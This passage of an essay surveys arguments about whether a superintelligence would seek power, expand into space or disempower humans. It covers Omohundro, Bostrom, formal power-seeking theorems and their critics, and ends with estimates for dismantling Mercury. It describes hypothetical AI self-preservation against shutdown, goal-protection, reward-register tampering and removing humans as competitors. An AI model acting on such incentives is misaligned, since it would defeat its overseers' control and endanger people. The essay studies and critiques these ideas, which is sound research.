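# Would a superintelligence expand, observe or deal with humans? Its instrumental incentives and their physical limits

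## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligent agent is a system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and acts to achieve its goals. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, computer scientists and physicists have argued for years about whether such an agent would spread into space, how much it would try to learn about the world, and what would happen to humans.

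Predictions of what a superintelligence would do differ widely. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler, in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), expects AIs to leave the Earth for good. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects an AI that is indifferent to humans to burn the biosphere for fuel and surround the Sun with collectors. Elon Musk thinks a superintelligence would find a world with humanity in it more interesting than one without, Fortune reported in 2023. Soares assumes the AI is indifferent, while Musk has in mind one built to be as curious as possible, so much of the disagreement is about what a superintelligence would want.

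The question is timely in late 2026 because some forecasters now think superintelligence is close. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026) replied in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that their evidence is about the automation of AI research and doesn't settle whether that would lead to superintelligence.

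### Goals and utility

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps achieve something else. If a traveler buys a plane ticket to see her sister in San Francisco, the visit is her final goal (or near enough) and buying the ticket is an instrumental one. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, warns against concluding from a plane full of ticket-holders that the passengers enjoy buying tickets. When the agent is a machine, "wants" means only that it picks actions because it expects them to lead to a certain result, whether or not it has feelings.

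To compare goals and risks on one scale, economists use a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the agent wants them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in a 2008 conference talk that he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), imagined a chess-playing robot that also plays checkers and has to decide between the two. Suppose, with numbers made up for the purpose, that a won game of chess is worth 3 to it and a won game of checkers 1. It has an hour. It can play one game of chess with an even chance of winning, or two games of checkers that it is sure to win. Each choice gives it a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the expected utility of a plan π is the probability-weighted average over its lottery:

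EU(π) = Σ P(outcome | π) × U(outcome)

Chess has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, and checkers has 2. So the robot plays checkers, although it would rather win at chess.

Omohundro argued that a powerful AI would behave as if it had a utility function because an agent without one wastes resources by its own standards. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off. Competitors exploit the inconsistencies they discover, but a system that can rewrite itself, he argued, has reason to find and fix all of them if doing so takes little effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less sure. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he pointed out that an agent loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs if it never expects to meet anyone who would use bets to exploit them, and it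 avoids the effort of fixing them. That seems right, so the utility function is an idealization that describes agents with much to lose from inconsistency better than it describes agents in general.

A robot's best plan also depends on what its utility function measures. Omohundro's chess robot presumably keeps a register of how many games it has won. If its utility is the number in the register, the best plan is to raise that number without playing chess. Tampering with the register gains it nothing if its utility is the number of games it has actually won.

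### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergent goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that AIs with very different goals would behave in similar ways. It defines a "drive" as a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Better algorithms would help the robot win for the rest of its existence, so it has reason to improve itself. A botched change could hurt it for just as long, so it also has reason to study how it works and specify its goals exactly before changing anything. It will protect its utility function, because a successor with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones (as when an arsonist turns a book-loving agent into one that burns books). It will resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while it is off. And it will try to acquire space, time, matter and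 free energy (energy that can do work), because having more of them helps with almost every goal.

He allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its own utility function and show its rivals the result to deter them.

Bostrom kept Omohundro's idea but disliked the word "drive". People reliably file tax returns without feeling any drive to do so, and he thought an AI's instrumental goals would be more like that. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five such things, which match Omohundro's drives only roughly, and his list has no separate entry for Omohundro's tendency toward economic rationality.

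| Omohundro's drive | Bostrom's convergent goal | What it chiefly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Self-preservation | The agent's continued existence |
| Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity | The agent's own aims |
| Self-modeling and self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement | Information, and the means of processing it |
| Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection | Getting more out of each unit of matter and energy |
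| Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition | Getting more matter and energy |

Two rows are devoted to matter and energy. Information gets less attention. Omohundro discusses self-knowledge, meaning knowledge of the agent's own workings. Bostrom included knowledge of the outside world under cognitive enhancement, and remarked that agents will value many kinds of information but not information that could never change a decision. Arbital lists learning about the world as a separate convergent strategy. The standard picture therefore includes an incentive to learn about the outside world, but it is less developed than the incentive to acquire resources. The incentives in the top two rows don't directly concern resources or knowledge, but they can still give an agent reason to control whatever might switch it off or rewrite it.

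How much does a claim of convergence commit anyone to? It is a claim about most goals, by default. An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips without superconductors will not build superconducting cables, however useful most other agents would find them. Nor is it enough to show that a strategy beats doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get the traveler to San Francisco, and so would a $400 one, so the usefulness of the expensive ticket tells an onlooker nothing about what she will buy. A strategy is convergent only if, for most goals, no better plan leaves it out. (Researchers have since tried to prove theorems of this kind, which are a subject of their own.)

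The agent's incentives also depend on its position relative to other agents. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one agent to impose its will on all others. Bostrom's strongest claims about unlimited acquisition concern an agent in roughly that position, with no serious rivals or opposition, which he calls a singleton. He was much more guarded about an agent that cannot rule out other superintelligences, writing that strategic considerations complicate its incentives in ways nobody fully understands. Different assumptions about the agent's position can lead people who otherwise agree to different conclusions. When a critic in the comments under Soares's essay predicted that humans would most likely die in a fight between AI systems over resources, Soares attributed their disagreement to how hard each thought it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage and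 end such fights early.

### The orthogonality thesis

An obvious objection is that a mind that clever would see that paperclips are a silly thing to want and that people matter.

Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point can move along one without moving along the other. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which makes the thesis much easier to accept. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Perhaps he is, but he could still be a brilliant planner and use that skill to schedule his operations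 for Tuesdays.

The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but it does not depend on that view. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels bound to act on them, a system could be superb at planning and lack the ability to grasp them. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may be unable to have complicated motives, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

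The argument about expansion depends on this thesis because instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with a wide range of final goals. If every sufficiently intelligent agent ended up benevolent, contemplative or content with little, superintelligences would have only a narrow range of goals, and it would hardly matter what a superintelligent paperclip-maker had reason to do. If the thesis is true, someone who expects a superintelligence to be gentle or curious has to explain why it would have those traits.

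The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, but people sometimes use it to support stronger claims. Bostrom said that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also does not show that strange goals are probable, which would require a further premise about how developers build these systems. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky supply one in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can hardly predict or shape. A reader can accept the orthogonality thesis and still doubt this premise.

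### Foreseeing the aim without foreseeing the moves

The standard argument that we can still forecast something about an agent cleverer than us, even when its goals are so open, comes from chess. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict its moves when they made it stronger than themselves, but they could still predict that it would steer toward a win.

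Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* (named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem when he tried to write a character smarter than himself) makes the point more precise by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. A spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are twenty legal moves and the spectator has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5 percent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those same probabilities. The spectator's predictions of each program's next move are therefore identical, yet nobody would expect them to get the same results. An unexpected move by Deep Blue probably means that it has seen something the spectator missed, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

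Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives a similar example outside chess, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport.

In both cases, though, the forecaster knows the final goal, whereas nobody knows the final goal of a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Instrumental convergence is supposed to fill this gap by letting the forecaster predict what the agent will need, whatever its final goal is. Such predictions are least likely to be wrong when they are vague. The chess analogy supports a forecast like "It will acquire energy." Forecasting that "it will take that energy from the Earth first" or "it will go to the asteroids and leave the Earth alone" is much closer to predicting a particular chess move, and to defend either one a forecaster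 has to work through the resources required, the distances and the physical limits. Bostrom likewise wrote that an agent's pursuit of the convergent goals is predictable but its specific actions are not.

### Four ways of treating humans

What would happen to humans depends on which of several different things the agent does, and arguments that it would do one often don't help show whether it would do another.

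A superintelligence might ignore humans, in the sense that none of its plans includes a step aimed at them, and still harm them. For example, if it enclosed the Sun to capture energy, the Earth would freeze.

A superintelligence might also use humans as workers, trading partners, objects of study or raw material. Bostrom observed in a footnote that humans might be a threat to such an agent and are certainly a physical resource.

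Removing humans means ending their ability to interfere. Killing everyone would do this, and so, in principle, would disarming them. As a motive, Soares stresses that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real competitor to the first.

Preserving humans means making some effort to keep them in existence. It matters what exactly the agent keeps. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values its own history and therefore stores human brains in amber, or a file recording how the atoms were arranged. That would preserve information about people without keeping any people alive.

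Using humans is easy to confuse with preserving them, since an agent that has a use for humans will keep some of them alive. The difference appears when the agent finds something that serves its purpose better. Soares gives the example of horses, whose population fell steeply after the invention of the automobile. He writes that the remaining horses are there because some humans care about them and enjoy their company.

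## Why more resources help almost any goal, and what has been proved

An agent with ten power stations can do everything it could do with one, because it can leave the other nine switched off. If acquiring the extra nine has no drawbacks, they can only widen its choices, whether the agent is a paperclip-maker or a charity. That is most of the intuition behind calling resource acquisition a convergent goal. But building or seizing power stations takes time, uses up materials and provokes opposition, so whether an agent goes after more resources depends on these drawbacks as well as on what the resources would let it do.

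Several researchers have tried to prove that more resources help with "most" goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), gives a version that assumes less about the agent's goals and surroundings than earlier ones did.

### Decision trees and random goals

Tarsney describes the agent's situation as a decision tree. At some branching points the agent chooses, at others the branch is random with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three). A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its choice points, possibly at random, so each strategy yields one lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about from its current position in the tree.

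Each branch leads to a smaller tree with its own set of lotteries, so choosing between two branches means choosing between two sets. An agent that maximizes expected utility values each set at the expected utility of its best lottery, and takes the branch whose set has the higher value.

Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by treating its utility function as the result of a random draw, on a scale from 0 to 1, and he puts only three conditions on the draw:

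- Symmetry: if two outcomes swap utilities, the new function is exactly as likely as the old one.
- Regularity: every region in the space of possible utility functions has some probability, however small.
- Non-uniformity: the agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals to speak of.

He doesn't assume that utilities are independent of each other or evenly spread. A "random agent" has a utility function drawn this way and picks at random between equally good options.

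Convergence comes in three strengths. Suppose a random agent must choose between two branches, one ranked higher in power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked branch as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher-ranked branch, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every draw that meets the three conditions.

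### Four ways to have more power

The simplest way for one branch to give more power than another is inclusion, where its set contains every lottery in the other set and at least one more. Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The larger set is never worse, because it also contains whichever lottery the agent likes best in the smaller set. The larger set is sometimes better because of the lotteries that only it contains. The agent can randomize between strategies, so the smaller set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its own lotteries. For any extra lottery, a standard theorem of geometry then guarantees a flat surface with that lottery on one side and the whole smaller set on the other. That surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Very similar utility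 functions rank it the same way, and regularity gives this group of functions a positive probability. In all other cases the agent is indifferent and tosses a coin, so its overall chance of taking the larger set is above one half.

An example shows the size of the effect. An agent chooses between two branches, one that leads to outcome B for certain and one that gives it a free choice among A, B and C. The example adds an assumption that Tarsney leaves out, that the agent's utilities for the three outcomes are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. With probability 2/3, B is not the agent's favorite, and it takes the free choice. With probability 1/3, B is its favorite, so the two branches are worth the same to it and it picks one by a coin flip. The probability that it takes the free choice is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. With ten outcomes, it would be 19/20.

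Interiority is a stricter condition. It requires the smaller set to lie inside the larger one without touching its edge, so that from any lottery in the smaller set the agent can now move a little in every direction. By Proposition 2, power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another gains from it, because the agent can start from the best lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability from the outcome it likes less to the one it likes more without leaving the larger set.

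Such an agent will also pay for the extra power. Suppose it assigns utilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 to three outcomes and faces an equal chance of each, which it can't alter. Its expected utility is 1/2. Now suppose it could gain the ability to move 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. It would move it from the worst to the best, which is worth 0.1 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 0.05 to it. If trying to gain this ability carries a risk p of ending up with the worst outcome for certain, the agent breaks even when

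(1 − p) × 0.55 + p × 0.25 = 0.50

so p = 1/6, and it would accept any risk smaller than that. This is a high price for a modest ability, though the figure depends entirely on the utilities. An agent that gains power only by inclusion might not accept any risk at all, since the additional lotteries may be ones it has no use for.

Tarsney argues that these two kinds of power cover several items on the list of convergent goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows from its doing nothing. Under a slight idealization, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns, a result related to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. All-purpose resources like money, energy and computing power correspond most closely to interiority if they make the agent better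 at whatever it attempts. Tarsney calls this link more tenuous than the others because few resources help with every possible end.

In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities that the other closes, so neither set of possibilities contains the other. To compare more of these cases, Tarsney treats outcomes as interchangeable. If one option lets the agent control whether A or B happens and another lets it control whether C or D happens, the two seem to give it equal power. Someone who doesn't know the agent's goals has no reason to expect it to care more about one pair than the other.

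With relabeling allowed, inclusion becomes only weakly convergent (Proposition 3). It is at least weakly convergent because symmetry makes a random agent equally likely to prefer a set or its relabeled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive. Tarsney shows that it can fail to be strictly convergent, using an agent that can go up or down. Going up gives a lottery with chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) of outcomes A, B and C. Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B turns the lottery for going up into the first of the two for going down, so going down gives more power. But both lotteries for going down give B a higher chance and A a lower chance than going up does. An agent that prefers A to B therefore goes up, one that prefers B to A goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery helps only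 agents that would have gone down anyway.

The last kind of power requires the relabeled copy to lie wholly inside the larger set, and it is strictly convergent (Proposition 4). By symmetry, leaving ties aside, half of random agents prefer the small set to its copy and half prefer the copy. Those that prefer the copy also prefer the large set, which contains it. Agents that rate the small set and its copy equally rate the large set higher than both, since it surrounds the copy and leaves room to improve on it. So do some agents that slightly prefer the small set to its copy, and therefore more than half of random agents prefer the large set to the small one. This kind of power is not absolutely convergent, because an agent that cares only about B will choose a small set of lotteries in which B is nearly certain over a large set in which A is nearly certain.

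| Kind of power | When a branch gives more of it | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Its set contains all of the other set and more | Is more likely to take that branch |
| Interiority | The other set lies wholly inside its set | Takes it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Its set contains a relabeled copy of the other set and more | Is at least as likely to take it |
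| Permuted interiority | A relabeled copy of the other set lies wholly inside its set | Is more likely to take it |

### Why no ranking covers everything, and why absolute power is different

Proposition 5 rules out any measure that gives each situation a single number for an agent's power, such that a random agent tends to go where the number is higher. In the three-outcome version of the proof, the agent chooses between two branches. One lets it strike out any one outcome and then gives the other two equal chances. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one terrible (utility 0) gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and 4/5 from the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and two terrible gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. A random draw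 can satisfy symmetry, regularity and non-uniformity while producing almost only agents of the first type, or almost only agents of the second, so no ranking of the two branches predicts the behavior of both populations.

Agents that are easy to please want protection against the few bad outcomes, while agents that are hard to please want a better chance of the few good ones. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, striking out is the better choice whenever the middle utility is more than a third of the way from the lowest to the highest, which happens two times in three. A different assumption about the utilities could reverse this result.

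The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can be in a better position than that, whatever its utility function, so it no longer matters whether an agent is easy or hard to please. No agent will ever have exactly this power, but the value an agent places on a set of lotteries changes smoothly as the set changes, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. For the agent with utilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, full control would raise expected utility from 1/2 to 3/4, and it would accept up to a 1/2 risk of the worst outcome to get it. If it already expected 0.70, it would have less to gain and would accept at most a 1/10 risk.

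Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative about an AI that lives among many others of comparable strength, where seeking power is risky and means giving up pleasant alternatives. Bostrom is likewise more cautious about agents that have serious rivals. A forecaster therefore has to judge how likely a decisive strategic advantage is before the theorems are of much use.

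One person having power doesn't always mean that others have less. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza defer to each other so readily that any of them could get any topping by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't defer, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power will also seek to take it from others.

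### Earlier theorems about reinforcement learning

The best-known theorems are older and concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. They come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that reached its conference version in 2021. The agent moves step by step among a finite number of states. Each state has a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. An agent with γ near 1 is very patient. The paper defines the power of a state s as

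POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting from s can collect, R(s) is the reward at s (which the agent can no longer affect), and E is the average over possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1. If the rewards for each state are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

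"Most" reward functions here means most of the rearrangements you get by taking any reward function and shuffling which state gets which reward. Suppose that the possibilities after one action contain a relabeled copy of the possibilities after another, and that the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action. Then at least as many rearrangements make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. For agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, this means that most rearrangements favor staying out of any particular dead end, so such agents tend to avoid shutdown, which is a dead end. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of final situations by dodging the ghost and only one by running into it, so most reward functions favor dodging, even those unrelated to the game's score.

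*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* links POWER to behavior more loosely than its title suggests. An appendix describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a longer route to reward. The paper conjectures that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but cautions that it does not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

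Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the requirement that the agent act optimally. Suppose Pac-Man can die at once, end up with a cherry or end up with an apple, and the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders. The argument depends on whether changing the agent's settings can redirect it from death to other outcomes, not on whether it maximizes anything. If for every setting that leads to death there are n different ones that lead elsewhere, then at least n times as many settings avoid death as choose it. The theorem doesn't cover a program that picks death whatever its settings.

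### Having power and going after it

The critic Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that resources and technology would be useful to a superintelligence, and that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time and he might fail. He adds that if power just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, in the same way that free birthday candles are.

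Tarsney answers that his theorems do apply to pursuit, since they show that an agent may make sacrifices and take risks to gain power. That is true, and the example with the 1/6 risk illustrates it. But the 1/6 came from the utilities in that example. The theorem alone guarantees only that some risk, perhaps a tiny one, is worth taking.

Whether a superintelligence would find the drawbacks of an action small depends on its goals as well as its abilities. Gallow points out that a drawback is something the agent would rather avoid, so assuming that every drawback would be small already assumes something about what the agent wants. A machine that only wants to calculate digits of π may want to avoid spending even a second on conquest. Better technology does reduce some drawbacks, like the energy that a rocket needs, whatever the agent wants. I therefore think the argument from a superintelligence's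 abilities is stronger than Gallow allows, but it isn't sufficient by itself.

### What random desires would favor

Gallow then assumes, though he doubts it, that a superintelligence's desires are random, and works out what follows. His random draw of desires is stricter than Tarsney's in one respect, because how much the agent values one possible world is independent of how much it values any other. He also counts the agent's own choice as part of each world, so getting B by two different routes results in two different worlds, and the agent may value them differently.

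Under these assumptions, any available act is the single best choice for infinitely many possible desires (Proposition 2). Random desires are equally likely to favor either of any two acts (Proposition 3). When n acts are available, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being chosen, or at least 25 percent when there are three (Proposition 5).

Three biases still produce some convergence. The first favors acts that leave less to chance (Proposition 4), if we also assume that the utilities of worlds follow a common bell curve. An act's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of the worlds it might lead to, and averages of many independent numbers tend to stay close to the middle. From an outsider's point of view, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of those worlds. This square root is 1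 for an act with one sure result and 1/2 for an even gamble over four worlds. When three or more acts compete, the ones with a wide spread are more often the best (and more often the worst). In Gallow's illustration, three acts that differ in this way have probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 percent of being the best.

The second bias is toward keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will end up with A if it changes its desires, but can choose between A and B if it keeps them. Keeping them is better two times in three, because it gives the agent the better of two independent draws rather than a single draw. The third bias, toward acts that allow more choices later, works the same way. If a new prize is on offer each day and taking one ends the game, the agent will very probably wait on the first day, because today's prize has to be better than all the later ones.

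None of these is a bias toward resources, and Gallow doubts that they add up to one. Power opens up later choices, so more plans begin by gaining it, and the third bias favors those plans. But they are also harder to predict, because an agent can't foresee everything that new technology will lead it to do, so the first bias counts against them. In the online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow said he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

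A commenter there gave what seems the best reply, which is that Proposition 3 compares complete plans, while the convergence thesis is about first steps. Nearly all of the best plans may start by improving technology, even if each such plan is only as likely to beat a given rival plan as to lose to it. The earlier choice between B for certain and a free choice of A, B or C shows how. In Gallow's version, the certain B and the freely chosen B are different worlds, so there are four plans, and any two of them are evenly matched. But three of the four begin with the free choice, so the agent takes it with probability 3/4, which is less than the 5/6 in Tarsney's version but still well above one half.

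Gallow's warning that more choices need not mean survival is harder to assess. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because so many plans begin with playing. This result depends heavily on treating "safe after one round" and "safe after two rounds" as worlds whose values are unrelated. Another commenter objected that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that does so, and would rather survive, gains almost nothing from extra rounds and takes a one-in-six chance of dying in each. So the example shows what follows from independent desires, but it is weak evidence about any plausible agent.

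Gallow's caution is more convincing on human extinction. A plan to get rid of people depends on how they respond, which is hard to predict, even if a world without them might be more predictable. Other agents also tend to create decisions for the AI, so removing them may leave it fewer choices later. And an act can be very unlikely even when a bias makes it more likely than the alternatives. For example, someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly pick neither.

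### From some power to all of it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks that arguments for catastrophe need three claims: that power is useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad wants to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. Hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, and not only because most people expect to fail.

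The informal argument for the stronger claim is that developers will deploy AIs with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that goals can be wrong without being dangerous. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything else. Reinforcement learning does produce odd goals. One agent was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. But Thorstad argues that these were simple systems and that more capable ones understand instructions better. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

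That answer shows that the model could state the objection, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power. Experiments on how language models behave when they can act could help answer that question. Thorstad himself distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). He allowed that someone could argue that a superintelligence would have the first without the second, but he criticized the theorems for assuming this without arguing for it. That criticism is fair, since the orthogonality thesis shows only that such a mind is possible.

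### What counting goals can show

Among the formal results, Thorstad mainly criticizes those of Turner and colleagues, and he expects his objections to apply to the theorems that build on them. (His earlier paper also criticized a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that divides the universe into regions.) The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and he sees no argument that an agent would have to disempower humanity to do either. As the theorems define power, an agent seeks it whenever it puts itself in a better position to reach its goals, even if those goals are to help people or save the whales.

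He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and Turner's theorem then implies that most reward functions favor entering it. If this predicts how real agents would behave, developers have an easy way to make AIs harmless. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would regard the harmless states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behavior, and the theorem gives little reason to expect agents to resist ordinary shutdown.

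The second alternative is the damaging one, because whoever writes the model chooses how many states it has. Splitting one boring outcome into a thousand changes the count without changing what any agent has reason to do.

A related objection is that an agent may have been unlikely to acquire the rearranged reward functions. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values produces another valid reward function, under which he would rob her, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the rearrangements that favor crime but makes him no more likely to become a criminal. Similarly, we can infer little from the fact that most rearrangements of an AI's goals favor avoiding shutdown, unless training could easily have produced those rearrangements.

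Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training. They consider only goals that fit everything the agent did in training. For example, the training levels of the game CoinRun always had the coin at the far end, so an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end behave identically until someone moves the coin. They then consider a trained agent in a new situation where it could shut down. If shutting down is best under one goal, we can make another goal by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state to which the agent could return again and again. A patient enough agent with the new goal will prefer that state to shutdown, and since neither state came up in training, the new goal fits the training just as well as the old one. With n such states, every goal that favors shutdown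 has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is 90 percent when n is nine.

This is an improvement, but Krakovna and Kramar still assume that the agent's goal is equally likely to be any of those that fit its training, one of the simplifications they would like others to relax. They also assume that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state from training. A goal of obeying shutdown requests fits the training data too. Training might strongly favor that goal or a worse one, and the proof does not establish which.

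These objections apply to only some of Tarsney's results. Permuted inclusion and permuted interiority depend on relabeling outcomes, as Turner's theorems do, so Dreamland is a problem for them as well. Plain inclusion and interiority don't require counting goals. Whatever an agent wants, a set of lotteries that contains a smaller set is at least as good for it, and if the smaller set lies entirely in the larger one's interior, the larger is better for any agent that has preferences at all. The random draw isn't essential to these results. So extra resources that come with no conditions are good for almost every agent, including one that wants only to help people. Much of this also holds for near-absolute power, because the options it gives an agent include, or nearly include, everything else the agent could do.

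The claim becomes much weaker when acquiring the resources has downsides, such as harm to people, because whether the resources are worth the downsides depends on the agent's goal. Tarsney assumes that agents care only about final outcomes, but he also considers what would change if some disliked seeking power in itself. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so convergence in the weaker senses might survive. But developers try to train AI systems to dislike seeking power, and whether they succeed is an empirical question.

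The random draw only represents our ignorance of an agent's goals, and that ignorance is not evidence that training produces random goals. If someone who doesn't know what her neighbor eats for breakfast guesses evenly across everything in a supermarket, she will wrongly conclude that the neighbor probably eats something that isn't breakfast food, because most of what a supermarket sells isn't. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of actual future AIs as anything close to random. Predicting how much an AI would give up for more resources, or whom it would harm to get them, requires evidence about the goals that training actually produces.

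## How far a superintelligence could expand, and why it might stop

How much an agent would risk for more resources depends partly on how much there is to get and how hard it is to reach. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the most detailed estimate in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to understand why no aliens have turned up, so they worked out how humanity could send machines to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will learn to do deliberately whatever nature already does, and to automate any task they can perform. Living cells copy themselves, for example, so under the first assumption machines could too. A superintelligence would presumably develop these abilities sooner than we would.

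### Taking Mercury apart

The project starts with energy. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and almost all of it misses the planets. A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, would capture most of a star's light with a very large set of collectors. Each collector follows its own orbit around the star, so the swarm doesn't need the strength of a solid shell.

Armstrong and Sandberg propose building their Dyson swarm out of Mercury, which is rich in iron and close to the Sun. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square meters. Half of the planet's mass spread over that area would provide 3.9 kilograms per square meter, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick. Mirrors could be far thinner than that, so half of Mercury would be more than enough.

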